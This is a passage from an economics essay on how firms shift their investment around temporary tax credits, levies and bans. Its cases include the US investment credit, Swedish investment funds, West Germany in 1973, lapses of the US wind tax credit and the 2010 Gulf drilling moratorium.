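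The yearly cost of using a machine shows why. Suppose that a new machine costs $1 before tax credits. Let $k$ be the credit today, $k'$ the credit the firm expects a year from now, $r$ the interest rate and $\delta$ the yearly rate of depreciation. Leaving other taxes aside, the cost of buying now and owning the machine for a year is

$$c = (1-k)(1+r) - (1-\delta)(1-k')$$

The first part is the price after the credit, plus a year's interest. The second is what the machine is worth a year later, when buyers could get a new one at the price after next year's credit. With interest at 6 percent and depreciation at 10 percent, the results are:

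| Credit today | Credit expected next year | Cost of a year's use, per $1 of price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 14.9 cents | |
| None | None | 16.0 cents | +7.5% |
| None | 7% | 22.3 cents | +50% |
| 7% | None | 8.6 cents | −42% |

Permanently abolishing the credit raises the cost of using a machine for a year by 7.5 percent. Suspending it for a year raises that cost by 50 percent, because a machine bought at full price loses value when the credit returns and makes new machines cheaper. The last row shows the incentive to rush before a suspension. If firms see an even chance that the credit will return within the year, suspending it raises the cost by about 29 percent. A model that ignores expectations gives 7.5 percent in all these cases. These figures show how strongly firms want to shift their purchases, but supply limits how much they can.

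Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott took the argument further in *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (1977), which also used an investment credit as an example. A government estimates how firms respond to the credit and sets whatever level seems best at the moment. Firms learn how the government behaves and change their investment plans, which makes the estimates wrong, so the government re-estimates and adjusts the credit again. They argued that in some cases this process may never settle down, and that even if it does, the outcome can be worse than if the government had never used the credit to steer the economy.

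The American record from 1966 to 1971 suggests how a credit meant to stabilize investment could destabilize it. If Congress usually withdraws the credit in booms and restores it in slumps, firms have reason to order early when a boom begins and to wait when business weakens. That would make booms stronger and slumps deeper. It is hard to establish whether firms behaved this way after 1967, because booms and slumps change investment for many other reasons. Gore had reached a similar conclusion without a model. In his dissent from the 1967 restoration bill, he complained of an "on-again-off-again tax policy" and proposed that Congress keep taxes steady and adjust government spending instead.

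## Temporary investment taxes in Sweden and West Germany

American firms in the 1960s could only guess when Congress would next change the tax credit. Swedish firms could better predict changes because their government had announced that it would make investment cheaper in recessions, and it did so repeatedly from 1958. West Germany taxed investment in 1973 and dropped the tax the same year.

### Sweden's levies of the 1950s

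Sweden first tried to restrain booms by taxing investment. In January 1951 a government bill, Kungl. Maj:t (1951), proposed a temporary tax on certain investment in inventories and equipment to hold back less urgent projects. In *The Swedish Investment Funds System as a Stabilization Policy Rule*, the economist John Taylor (1982) dates the investment taxes to 1952–53 and 1955–57. Firms therefore knew that the government favored such a tax almost a year before the first period began.

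The parliamentary record, Riksdagen (1955), lists a debate on November 2, 1955, about an investment levy for 1956. According to Taylor's dates, a levy was already in force, and there was another in 1957. A firm that delayed a project from 1955 to 1956 to escape the levy gained nothing. If a government renews a one-year levy each autumn, firms have much less reason to wait than if they believed it would end as first scheduled.

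Sweden's other tool instead made investment cheaper in slumps. In *Some Fiscal and Monetary Policy Experiments in Sweden*, the economist Assar Lindbeck counts both among the country's experiments with new policy tools.

### How the investment funds worked

Sweden's investment funds had existed since 1938, but they became useful against recessions only after a 1955 law. A company could set aside up to 40 percent of its pre-tax profit in a fund and deduct that amount from its taxable income. It had to deposit 46 percent of the sum (40 percent before 1961) at the central bank, where the money earned no interest, and could use the rest as it liked. Tax on profits averaged about 52 percent, so the deposit cost less than the tax it replaced, even if the company never got the money back.

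In a recession the authorities could release the funds. A firm that invested during a release could withdraw, tax-free, an amount equal to 46 percent of its spending from its own deposit. It could also deduct a further 10 percent of the spending from taxable income, but it gave up the normal depreciation deductions. Taylor calculates the net gain with tax at 50 percent and a discount rate of 6 percent. On a factory building costing 1 million kronor, a firm would withdraw 460,000 kronor, save 50,000 through the extra deduction and lose depreciation deductions worth 215,000, for a net gain of 295,000. On machinery the gain was only 95,000, because firms could normally write off machinery very quickly, so the depreciation deductions they gave up were worth much more.

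A release therefore temporarily cut the price of a factory building by almost 30 percent, about four times the discount under the American credit. At 6 percent interest and 2 percent annual depreciation, that would justify building more than three years before the firm needed the space. In practice, a firm got the discount only until it had withdrawn its whole deposit. The months between releases resembled the American suspension, since a firm that waited might get a lower price.

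### The release of 1962–63

The Labor Market Board, a government agency, watched the economy and decided when to release the funds, without a fixed formula. In early 1962 it told firms with deposits that a release was likely soon, and on May 11 it announced one for construction. Firms had to start their projects before November 1 and could use the funds only for work done and materials bought between July 1, 1962, and April 30, 1963. A release for machinery followed later in 1962.

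Under these dates, a firm about to start building in May was better off waiting seven weeks until July, while one that needed a new plant in 1964 had a strong reason to begin by October 1962. The funds would cover only the first ten months of a two-year project begun in July, so quick projects gained most. Officials and firms openly discussed an extension in case the recession lasted, but the economy recovered and the release ended on schedule.

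Eliasson (1965), in *Investment Funds in Operation*, studied this release by asking firms what they would have built without the funds. Taylor reports that their answers implied the release had raised investment by about enough to offset the usual fall in a slump. The effect on construction was five times the effect on equipment, roughly in line with the difference in the discount. There was also some evidence that firms had switched to projects they could finish sooner. Firms that hoped for further releases had some reason to exaggerate the effect, but the difference between construction and equipment is harder to explain by exaggeration.

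Taylor's data can be used to look for a drop after each release. The discounts are yearly averages and include the value of normal depreciation, so they never fall to zero.

| Year | Months of release | Effective discount on buildings | Investment in manufacturing buildings (billion 1975 kronor) | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 9 | 39% | 2.21 | 5.6% |
| 1960 | 0 | 16% | 2.60 | 3.4% |
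| 1961 | 0 | 17% | 3.19 | 5.6% |
| 1962 | 6 | 35% | 2.99 | 4.3% |
| 1963 | 4 | 30% | 2.92 | 4.9% |
| 1964 | 0 | 17% | 2.31 | 7.8% |
| 1965 | 0 | 17% | 2.35 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 0 | 16% | 3.02 | 2.9% |
| 1967 | 8 | 40% | 3.16 | 2.8% |
| 1968 | 6 | 34% | 2.70 | 3.9% |
| 1969 | 3 | 24% | 2.90 | 6.0% |
| 1970 | 0 | 15% | 2.99 | 5.3% |

In 1964, the first full year after the release, investment in manufacturing buildings fell by 21 percent, although the economy grew faster than in any other year in the table. We would expect such a drop if firms had moved projects planned for 1964 into the release period. But investment rose by 18 percent in 1960, after the first release, and barely changed in 1970, after the third. One clear drop after three releases is suggestive, but yearly figures for a small industry vary for many reasons.

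The authorities also timed the releases imperfectly. The funds were open for nine months of 1959, when the economy was growing at 5.6 percent, and Taylor thinks the first and third releases may have lasted too long.

### Did firms learn to anticipate releases?

Taylor chose Sweden because the government had publicized its policy and followed it long enough for firms to learn it, which is rare. His model describes a firm that wants capital in proportion to its sales but also cares about what the capital costs. For a project that takes one year, investment is

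$$I_t = vY_{t+1} - \frac{1}{bd}\left[c_t - b(1-h)\,c_{t+1}\right] - (1-h)K_t$$

Here $Y_{t+1}$ is the demand the firm expects next year, $v$ is the capital it wants per unit of demand, and $K_t$ is the capital it has. The effective price of building is $c_t$ now, and the firm expects it to be $c_{t+1}$ next year. Capital wears out at the yearly rate $h$, $b$ is today's value of a krona received next year, and $d$ measures the cost of having the wrong amount of capital. With Taylor's values of 0.94 for $b$ and 0.026 for $h$, an expected price cut next year reduces building this year 92 percent as much as an equal price increase now would.

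The funds could therefore backfire, much as the American credit could. Firms that foresaw every release would stop building just as a recession began and rush to build just before the release ended, when the next boom was already under way. Taylor accepts this and argues that the system could steady investment only because firms could not forecast its timing perfectly.

Whether the model predicts such a backfire depends on how firms forecast demand. Taylor mostly assumed that they expect any slump or boom to fade. Such a firm never expects a recession that has not started, so it never delays investment before one to wait for a release. He also tried a version in which a slump can get worse before it gets better. Firms may then hold back in the first year because they expect building to be cheaper in the second. But this requires slumps that typically deepen, and he estimated that in Sweden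 the second year of a slump was, on average, about 36 percent closer to normal than the first.

Taylor's main evidence is how closely factory building followed economic growth. In the United States between 1961 and 1975, faster growth was followed by clearly more factory building. In Sweden over the same years, the link was close to zero, and in some estimates negative. It turned positive in a later sample that included more of the 1970s, when the funds were being released almost continuously. Taylor concluded that the funds had made investment steadier, and he found no sign that anticipation had made it less steady.

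Taylor was more cautious about how much of the difference the funds explain. In his model, without the funds, an extra krona of growth would have raised factory building by about 3.4 öre (hundredths of a krona) over three years, at most half the American figure. He attributed part of the remaining difference to how short Swedish slumps were in this period. The calculation isn't an independent test, because he assumed that growth had no effect on factory building while the funds were in use, and chose the model's unknown values to fit.

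In the discussion printed with the paper, Martin Baily suggested that Swedish factories might produce for export, so building would not follow the domestic economy. William Nordhaus answered that European investment usually does follow domestic conditions. Stanley Fischer raised an objection more relevant to anticipation. Firms sometimes had about six months' warning of a release, and yearly data can easily hide a delay of a few months. Taylor's results make a large, lasting freeze in investment before releases unlikely, but they can't rule out a short one.

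### West Germany in 1973

By the spring of 1973 West Germany was in a boom, and prices were rising much faster than in earlier booms, according to *Mut zur Stabilisierung* (1973), the annual report of the country's council of economic experts (Sachverständigenrat). In May the government introduced a package of restraints that included a levy on investment, at a rate of 11 percent according to the official statisticians' review *Die Entwicklung der Industrie 1973/74* (1974). The government also suspended declining-balance depreciation on equipment, under which a firm deducts a fixed percentage of a machine's remaining value each year and so gets most of its deductions early. It also withdrew a similar tax break for owner-occupied homes.

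The levy was a much larger burden on equipment than the slower depreciation. Suppose a machine lasts ten years and a firm could deduct 20 percent of the machine's remaining value each year. If the firm must instead deduct 10 percent of the original price each year, the delay costs it about 2.5 percent of the price, assuming 6 percent interest and a 50 percent tax rate, compared with 11 percent for the levy.

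The Bundesrat, the upper chamber of parliament, wanted to cut a separate 10 percent regional policy grant for certain investments to 7.5 percent. Its proposal, set out in *Gründe für die Einberufung des Vermittlungsausschusses zum Steueränderungsgesetz 1973* (1973), kept the full rate for goods ordered before February 19, 1973. Goods ordered between that date and the end of 1974 would get the lower rate even if they arrived later, as under the American rule of 1966. The Bundesrat adopted the proposal on May 25, three months after the cutoff, so firms could no longer rush in orders to keep the full grant. It said the roughly two-year period matched the limits on other measures in the government's program.

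A firm that expected the investment levy to last two years as well had little reason to wait, because each year of delay would save only 5.5 percent of the price. But on December 19 the government abolished the levy and restored declining-balance depreciation, both with effect from December 1, according to its annual economic report (Bundesregierung 1974). The levy had lasted seven months at most. A firm that guessed it would end early and waited that long to buy a machine earning 30 percent of its price a year would have saved 11 percent of the price and lost only about 8 percent, after allowing for the interest and depreciation it avoided.

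### The levy and the oil shock

Arab oil producers cut deliveries in the autumn of 1973, so simply comparing the economy before and after the levy would mix the levy's effects with those of the oil cuts. The timing helps to separate them, because the slowdown began before the oil shortage. In its report, signed on November 19, the council of experts wrote that the boom had clearly been weakening for some months, while oil restrictions for consumers and industry had been certain for only a few days.

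The council reported that demand from abroad remained strong in 1973 while West German firms became more reluctant to invest. The levy on domestic investment could explain this difference, because foreign buyers of German machines did not pay it. But tight credit could also explain it. The central bank was pursuing what the council called a sharply restrictive policy, and interest rates had risen noticeably. Growth also slowed slightly after the middle of the year in almost every Western industrial country, and most of them had no such levy. Isolating the levy's effect would require comparing domestic orders subject to it with similar orders that were exempt.

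The government attributed the weaker growth in demand mainly to its own stabilization policy and treated oil as an added source of uncertainty. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the differences between industries give it some support. Construction, textiles, clothing and shoes had weakened most, and the government blamed the fall in housing demand on its own measures and the central bank's. The drop in demand for road vehicles was the only one it linked directly, at least partly, to changes in the oil market.

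Oil probably mattered much more for 1974. Before the cuts, the council had forecast growth of about 2.5 percent for that year, assuming the restrictive policy would continue. By February the government hoped for growth of zero to 2 percent, even though it had already relaxed its policy. The levy ended too late to affect industry in 1973, and any recovery in orders in 1974 coincided with the oil crisis. The German case is therefore very weak evidence of how quickly investment restarts.

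### Australia's suspension without notice

Until early 1971, Australian manufacturers could deduct an extra 20 percent of the cost of new plant, on top of normal depreciation. On February 3, 1971, Prime Minister John Gorton (1971) announced in *Suspension of Investment Allowance on Plant and Equipment Used in Manufacturing* that the allowance would stop that same day, because investment in non-farm plant was already growing by more than 20 percent. He gave no end date. Firms had almost no time to react, but the Parliament of Australia's *Income Tax Assessment Act 1971* (1971) kept the allowance for spending under contracts they had signed by the end of that day.

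The Parliament of Australia's *Income Tax Assessment Act 1972* (1972) then limited the suspension to spending before February 14, 1972. Eligibility depended on when a firm incurred the expense, regardless of when it placed the order. A firm that ordered a machine in October 1971 and incurred the cost the following March therefore got the full allowance, whereas the original American law of 1966 would have denied it the credit. This made it less costly to order during the suspension, so suppliers could start work before it ended.

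### When firms expect the next one

When a government changes investment taxes regularly, firms have a reason to wait even before it announces a change. Suppose a factory would earn 20 percent of its price each year, and interest and loss of value come to 8 percent. Waiting a year then costs the firm 12 percent of the price. A release of the Swedish funds would save almost 30 percent, so waiting pays if the firm sees more than about a 40 percent chance of a release within the year. A 7 percent credit would not justify waiting that long even if the firm were certain to regain it.

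Swedish authorities began general releases in 1958, 1962 and 1967, or roughly one year in five, so in an ordinary year a release was too unlikely to make waiting worthwhile. The odds rose sharply once the Labor Market Board began contacting firms, as in early 1962. If firms then held back orders, they would have done so for only a few months. This could explain both why critics expected anticipation to cause trouble and why Taylor found no trace of it in yearly data.

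Governments can prevent some of this waiting by backdating the better terms, as the United States did in 1967 and West Germany did, by 18 days, in 1973. They can't easily backdate a levy, because people reject retroactive tax increases as unfair, as the economist Arthur Okun pointed out in a 1972 remark quoted by Baily. Their remaining option is to act on the day of the announcement, as Australia did, but this works less well once firms have learned which economic conditions lead to a levy.

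Firms can also learn that official end dates are unreliable. As their economies weakened, the United States ended its 1966 suspension after five months instead of almost 15, and West Germany dropped its levy within seven months. After such an episode, a firm facing another levy as a boom fades has reason to expect it to end early and to delay orders from the start.

By 1975 the Swedish government was extending the releases every year, whether or not there was a recession. Firms then had no reason to hurry to build before a release ended, and factory building once again rose and fell with the economy.

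## The lapses and renewals of the US wind power tax credit

American wind developers knew when their tax credit would expire, because the law gave the date, but they did not know whether Congress would renew it. Between June 1999 and December 2012, the credit expired four times, and Congress renewed it each time after a gap of between two days and nine months. During each gap, developers did not know how long the suspension would last or whether it would be permanent. The amount of new wind power fell by more than 70 percent in the year after each expiry.

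### A credit with an expiry date

Congress created the production tax credit in 1992. It gives the owner of a wind farm a credit for each kilowatt-hour the farm produces in its first ten years. The rate was originally 1.5 cents and had risen with inflation to 2.2 cents by 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Electricity Production Tax Credit* (2020) explains that existing farms keep their credits after the law expires. An expiry therefore affects only new farms. Until 2013, a farm qualified only if it was "placed in service" (had started operating) before the expiry date. When the credit expired on December 31, a farm that started operating in early January might miss out on all ten years of credits.

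Few developers could ignore the risk of losing the credit. Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, estimates that without it, about 22 percent of wind farms would have failed or earned no profit, and the rest would have earned 47 percent less on average.

The table shows new capacity in megawatts (MW) around each lapse. *Using the Federal Production Tax Credit to Build a Durable Market* (Wiser, Bolinger and Barbose, 2007) gives the dates of the first three lapses.

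| Credit expired | Congress renewed it | Added in the deadline year | Added a year later | Change | Added two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 1999 | December 19, 1999 | 659 | 67 | −90% | 1,693 |
| December 31, 2001 | March 9, 2002 | 1,693 | 455 | −73% | 1,663 |
| December 31, 2003 | October 4, 2004 | 1,663 | 373 | −78% | 2,424 |
| December 31, 2012 | January 2, 2013 | 13,131 | 1,087 | −92% | 4,854 |

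The figures for 2000 to 2005 are the differences between year-end totals in the Department of Energy's *Installed U.S. Wind Capacity and Wind Project Locations*, and the 1999 figure comes from the American Wind Energy Association's *Annual Wind Industry Report* (2009). Both 2001 and 2012 were record years, and 2003 came within 2 percent of the 2001 record. More than half of the capacity added in 2001 was in Texas, where a new state mandate, as well as the federal credit, encouraged renewable power.

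The length of the lapse had little to do with the depth of the slump. New capacity fell by 78 percent after the credit expired for nine months, and by 92 percent after it expired for two days. Developers added only 67 MW in 2000, even though the credit was in force all year. They had until the end of 2001 to qualify, so they had little reason to hurry.

The slump of 2013 was the most extreme. The energy research group RMI reported that the country added 1.6 MW in the first quarter, about the capacity of one turbine, and no large turbines in the second. Almost all of that year's new capacity arrived in the last three months, according to Windpower Engineering's *U.S. Wind Industry Fourth Quarter 2013 Market Report*. The two-day lapse in the credit therefore held back new installations for about nine months.

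### Why building stayed low after renewal

Developers generally needed 12 to 18 months to take a project from its main commitments to completion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Renewable Electricity* (2012). To finish a wind farm in mid-2013, a developer had to commit to it in the first half of 2012, when the credit was due to expire before the farm could open. Most developers did not take that risk, so they had almost no projects to complete in early 2013, whatever Congress did in January.

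*2012 Wind Technologies Market Report* (Wiser and Bolinger, 2013) describes a severe drop in turbine orders toward the end of 2012. Wind manufacturing jobs fell from 30,000 to 25,500 during a year of record installations, and some factories closed. Banks committed less money to new projects, and so did the investors who finance wind farms in return for the tax credits. Suppliers then needed months to recover, according to *AWEA Report*, an account of industry data in the trade magazine Wind Systems. American plants could make about 13,000 MW of turbines a year but lacked orders, so a shortage of factories cannot explain the slow restart.

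A developer also usually needs a long-term contract to sell the power before it can get financing for a project. Contracts signed in 2011 and 2012 averaged around $40 per megawatt-hour, and Wiser and Bolinger estimate that prices would have been at least $20 higher without the federal incentives. A developer who did not know whether the credit would return did not know whether to ask for $40 or $60. A utility that expected a renewal had no reason to sign at $60, and a developer who signed at $40 could lose heavily if the credit was not renewed.

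Barradale (2010) argues that the slumps came from the effect of this uncertainty on contract negotiations, not from the absence of the credit. This is consistent with Chen's estimate that most farms would have made some profit without the credit. Wiser and colleagues also thought that developers in the first three lapses probably expected a renewal and waited for it. They wrote that the slumps might have been milder if everyone had believed the credit was gone for good, because developers would have built the farms that were profitable anyway.

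Congress backdated every one of these renewals to the day the credit expired. A wind farm that opened during the lapse in February 2004, for example, received the credit after Congress acted in October. Developers therefore lost nothing in the end by building during a lapse. But they had no assurance of this before the vote, unlike firms awaiting the investment tax credit's return in 1967, so backdating gave them little reason to build before Congress acted.

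The 2013 slump was deeper than analysts had expected. In October 2012 the Congressional Research Service reported forecasts of 2,000 to 4,000 MW of new wind capacity for 2013 if Congress renewed the credit and 1,000 to 2,000 MW if it did not. Congress renewed it, but developers added only 1,087 MW. The most likely reason is that the new law no longer required them to finish projects in 2013 to claim the credit.

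### From finishing a wind farm to starting one

Under the January 2013 law, a wind farm qualified if its construction began before the end of that year. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, accepted either of two tests:

- **Physical work:** the developer had begun "physical work of a significant nature", either at the site or at a supplier's factory under a binding contract.
- **Share of costs:** the developer had paid or incurred at least 5 percent of the project's total cost.

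Developers then had about two years after the deadline to start operating the farm, which the government later extended to four.

The 5 percent test made it very cheap to qualify for the credit. At 2012 average prices, a 100 MW wind farm cost about $194 million. With typical winds, it would earn some $6.2 million in credits each year, worth about $43 million in total, discounted at 7 percent. To secure these credits, the developer had to spend $9.7 million on equipment that the project needed anyway. Buying it two years early would cost a little over $3 million in interest and lost value, at the 16 percent a year used earlier for a machine. Under the old rule, the developer would have had to finish the whole farm by the deadline to get the same credits.

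A rush can therefore include projects that are unlikely to be built. If a developer expects the credit to disappear and can resell the equipment, a 5 percent payment can be worthwhile even for a project with only a one in ten chance of going ahead. Data on starts then include many projects that may never produce power.

Under the new rule, developers rushed to start projects but no longer had to rush to finish them. At the end of 2013, the industry had a record 12,000 MW under construction, according to Wind Systems, but it had completed less than a tenth as much that year. It completed only 4,854 MW in 2014, so more than half of the capacity under construction was still unfinished a year later. Investment followed a similar pattern, falling from $25 billion in 2012 to $1.8 billion in 2013, as the Department of Energy (2014) reported, and recovering to $8.3 billion in 2014, according to the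 Department of Energy's *2014 Wind Technologies Market Report Highlights* (2015).

Contracts also recovered well before construction did. In 2013, utilities and companies signed agreements to buy power from nearly 8,000 MW of wind farms. According to Windpower Engineering, construction had not started on 5,200 MW of that capacity by the end of the year. Some of these projects may have met the tax deadline through payments alone.

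The credit expired again at the end of 2013, and Congress took 11 months to renew it. This was the longest lapse yet, but installations more than quadrupled in 2014 because projects begun in 2013 had already qualified for the credit. A law that protects projects already under way can therefore prevent a slump in building during a lapse, at least until developers run out of protected projects.

### The deadline of July 4, 2026

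In 2022 Congress promised to keep a tax credit for clean electricity until at least 2032, but it broke that promise three years later. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed on July 4, 2025, gave wind and solar developers one year to begin construction. A project that started later could get the credit only if it was in service by the end of 2027. The law set no date for the credit's return, and the Department of Energy welcomed the deadline as the end of subsidies for new projects in *Secretary Wright Applauds End of New Federal Wind and Solar Subsidies* (2026). The change is therefore a repeal rather than a suspension, but it shows how firms react to a year's notice and a rule that exempts projects already begun.

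For most large projects, only the 2026 date mattered. Securing a grid connection alone takes three to four years, according to *Paper Anniversary* (Nieboer, 2026), a note by an analyst at the energy data firm Enverus. A developer still waiting for a connection could not expect to open by 2027, but might be able to start some qualifying work by July 2026 and then have about four years to finish.

In August 2025 the Treasury tried to make this harder with Notice 2025-42, which abolished the 5 percent test for wind and for all but small solar projects, leaving only the physical work test. pv magazine's *Navigating the OBBBA cliff for solar tax credits* (2026) explains that digging foundations counted as physical work, but clearing land or building access roads did not. Factory work on a custom-made transformer also counted if the developer had a binding contract for it. Some solar developers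 planned to drive 10 to 20 percent of their steel piles by July to be safe.

The stricter rule therefore moved much of the rush from deposits to a few kinds of physical work. Transformers were popular because the IRS had already accepted them, but they were scarce, and waits could last years. Norman (2026) reports in *US solar developers are getting creative—and risky—ahead of the safe harbour deadline* that by June 2026 solar developers were hurrying to buy transformers, and factories could make only a limited number before the deadline. When a law accepts work on one component as proof that a project has started, demand for that component can jump well ahead of demand for everything else the project needs.

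On June 6, four weeks before the deadline, a federal court struck down the notice because the IRS had not properly explained why it was dropping a test that developers had used for more than a decade. The ruling restored the 5 percent test, but the government could still appeal (National Law Review, *Court Restores 5% Safe Harbor for Wind and Solar*, 2026), so a developer relying on a late deposit took some legal risk. Acharya expected the ruling to make little difference to projects (*Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance*, 2026). Many developers of large solar projects had prepared well in advance (Marshall, *5 questions answered as solar tax credits phase out*, 2026), and those who had already begun physical work did not need the easier test.

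Three days after the deadline, Nieboer put the wind and solar capacity under construction at 133,800 MW and rising. Completing all of it within four years would take more than 33,000 MW a year. The 133,800 MW includes projects that began long before the deadline or would have begun anyway, so it doesn't measure the rush. In 2025, Enverus had estimated that 57 percent of the onshore wind capacity waiting for grid connections, but only 30 percent of the solar, would be profitable without the credit. If that is right, the deadline mostly changed when the wind projects started, but it may have determined whether much of the solar capacity would be built at all.

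### How much building the deadlines moved

Developers added an average of about 7,100 MW a year across the boom of 2012 and the slump of 2013, close to the nearly 6,900 MW they had added in 2011. Including 2014 lowers the average to about 6,400 MW. Most of the extra building in 2012 therefore seems to have been moved forward from the next two years. This comparison is rough, because nobody knows what developers would have built with a stable credit, and cheap natural gas and weak growth in electricity demand were also holding wind power back.

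In Chen's model, a developer with a grid connection decides each year whether to build now and get the credit or wait for better and cheaper turbines. The less likely renewal seems, the stronger the reason to build now. Chen used years when the credit was secure to estimate how developers behave without a deadline, then worked out how much doubt about renewal would explain the earlier rush. The results imply that developers deciding in 2011 saw only about a 30 percent chance of renewal.

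Chen then simulated the same years with renewal certain. Developers would have started 53 percent fewer projects in 2011 and an average of 24 percent more a year from 2012 to 2018. The total number of projects would have been only 1 percent higher, so the deadline's effect in this model was almost entirely on timing. The projects it moved would otherwise have started about three and a half years later.

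But the rush reduced the amount of power produced. If renewal had been certain, total capacity would have been 6.3 percent higher and output 8.7 percent higher, mainly because more farms would have used later turbines. Farms started in 2014–18 produced 41 percent of their theoretical maximum in their first year, compared with 32 percent for those started in 2008–13. Turbine prices also fell, from around $1,700 per kilowatt in 2008–09 to less than $1,000 after 2015. A developer who built early to keep the credit had to use an older turbine for perhaps 30 years. Chen estimates the net loss to society at $5.9 billion, after counting the benefit of getting cleaner power sooner.

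But the 30 percent figure is uncertain. Its statistical margin of error runs from near zero to more than 70 percent. The model also assumes that developers would have expected any lapse to be permanent, although Congress had already renewed the credit after three lapses.

Developers of 42 percent of the capacity added in 2012 chose a cash grant instead of the credit, according to Wiser and Bolinger. To get it, they had to begin construction by the end of 2011 and finish by the end of 2012, and everyone knew that the grant would then end. Chen treats the two subsidies as a bundle, but developers probably started some of the 2011 projects to meet the grant's deadline. If so, they were less pessimistic about the credit than the model implies.

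Developers met the 2012 deadline mostly by making their investment decisions earlier, and only to a small extent by building faster. Ten times as many wind farms opened in December 2012 as in an average month of the previous 12 years, but the typical construction time stayed at about nine months.

Repeated deadlines may also have made wind farms more expensive. A preliminary analysis at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in late 2006 suggested that a longer-lasting credit could cut construction costs by 5 to 15 percent, partly because more US manufacturing would reduce transport costs. The turbine makers and developers whom Wiser and colleagues surveyed for their 2007 article also expected lower costs, but these firms stood to gain from a longer credit.

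In another simulation, Chen kept the chance of renewal the same but let developers learn the outcome before deciding whether to build. This recovered only 14 percent of the $5.9 billion loss. The rest came from developers' low expectations of the credit, which earlier news would not have raised on average.

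## The 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico

In the earlier cases, a firm could still invest during a suspension if it was willing to pay more. In May 2010 the US government instead banned drilling new oil and gas wells in deep water. Oil companies had dozens of expensive rigs in the Gulf of Mexico that they could no longer use. The ban formally ended on October 12, after four and a half months, but the government took another four and a half months to issue the first permit. Permitting took almost two years to return to its earlier pace.

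### From the blowout to the end of the ban

On April 20, 2010, a well that BP was drilling off Louisiana blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers. Oil poured into the Gulf for 87 days. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to drilling new wells in water more than 500 feet deep (Department of the Interior, *Suspension of Outer Continental Shelf (OCS) Drilling of New Deepwater Wells*, 2010). The order covered wells already approved and wells already being drilled, where crews had to stop at the first safe point and close the well. Deepwater wells that were already producing oil could continue. The order halted 33 rigs in the Gulf, according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, a summary by the presidential commission on the spill, posted by the drilling contractors' association IADC.

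Companies could not rush to start wells before the ban because it came without notice. The blowout made some restriction likely, but starting a well in early May would have helped only if the government had exempted wells already begun, and it exempted none. The offshore regulator, BOEMRE (2011), reported that Noble Energy had started a well four days before the blowout and had to stop on June 12 with the well unfinished. Australia's 1971 suspension, by contrast, had exempted contracts already signed.

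Companies that serve the drilling industry sued, and on June 22 a federal judge blocked the ban, ruling that they would probably succeed in showing it was arbitrary. Salazar appealed, and on July 12 he issued a new ban that was to last until November 30. In the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, he gave three reasons for it: investigators needed time to find out why the well had blown out, the industry needed time to develop better ways of containing a blowout in deep water, and the clean-up of BP's spill was using so much of the available equipment that there might not be enough for another spill.

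Drilling was therefore legal again for 20 days, while the government was openly trying to stop it. If fear of a second ban could cause a rush to drill, it should have done so then. But on July 8 an appeals court refused to restore the first ban because it saw no indication that drilling was likely to resume. Companies probably held back because deepwater wells take months. When Noble got its permit in 2011, it expected to need until May to finish a well it had already begun, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *First deep-water oil drilling permit since Gulf oil spill plays it safe*. A company that restarted in late June 2010 would probably have had to stop again before reaching any oil. It would also have had to meet safety requirements that the government introduced on June 8.

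Salazar lifted the second ban seven weeks early, after BP had sealed its well and the government had written new safety rules. The Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* ended the ban "effective immediately", but Salazar told the regulator not to approve a deepwater well until the company had met several conditions. The company's chief executive had to certify that it complied with all the rules, and the company had to prove that it could quickly get equipment to contain a blowout. In July, Salazar had considered exempting companies that met set criteria, but rejected the idea because too little was known to write the criteria. By October he had effectively adopted it, replacing a ban on all wells with conditions for each one.

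### How long permits took to recover

The table shows approvals of new deepwater wells.

| Period | Permits per month |
|---|---|
| Three years before the blowout | 7 |
| Year before the blowout | 6 |
| October 12, 2010, to June 29, 2011 | 1 |
| November 2011 to January 2012 | 3 |
| September 2012 | 7 |

The third row comes from BOEMRE's *Status of Drilling Permits Subject to Enhanced Safety and Environmental Requirements*. The other rows come from an index kept by a New Orleans business group, as reported in Offshore's *GoM E&P activity sees slow, steady resurgence* and Beaubouef's *Pace of deepwater permits continues to rise*.

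The first permit after the ban, issued on February 28, 2011, let Noble drill around the plugs it had put in its well the previous June. The first four permits were all for work that the ban had interrupted rather than for new projects, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that criticized the slow pace of permitting.

Other counts make the recovery look faster or slower, depending on when they start. *The State of Gulf Production* (Green, 2012) reports that a New Orleans newspaper counted 61 permits in the year from February 28, 2011, only slightly fewer than before the blowout. According to Hart Energy, the research firm IHS counted 51 in the year after the ban ended, about a third of the usual number. The newspaper's count starts with Noble's permit, so it leaves out the months companies spent waiting before then.

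Oil production reacted later than drilling, much as spending on machinery lagged behind orders in 1966. Deepwater oil production reached a record in 2010 because existing wells kept running, but the ban reduced the number of wells that could start producing later. *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium*, published by a group of federal agencies in September 2010, forecast that the Gulf would produce 31,000 fewer barrels a day in the last quarter of that year and 82,000 fewer in 2011. By March 2011 the government's energy statisticians expected 1.4 million barrels a day in 2011, 250,000 fewer than they had forecast just before the ban, according to the Institute for Energy Research. That revision reflects the ban, the slow permits and anything else the forecasters had learned in the meantime.

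### Why drilling did not resume in October

The main obstacle at first was containment equipment. BP had spent weeks improvising devices to stop its leak, and oil executives admitted to Congress that the industry had not been prepared for a deepwater blowout. According to BOEMRE, no company showed that it could contain one until mid-February 2011. Noble, which did so by contracting for the use of a capping stack, a device that crews lower onto a leaking well to close it, got its permit about two weeks later. By the end of June, the regulator had approved work on 17 wells that needed containment equipment.

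Companies could not have satisfied the government in October, because it had not yet said exactly what it would accept. On November 8 it explained what information it wanted, and on December 13 it issued further guidance, according to *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office.

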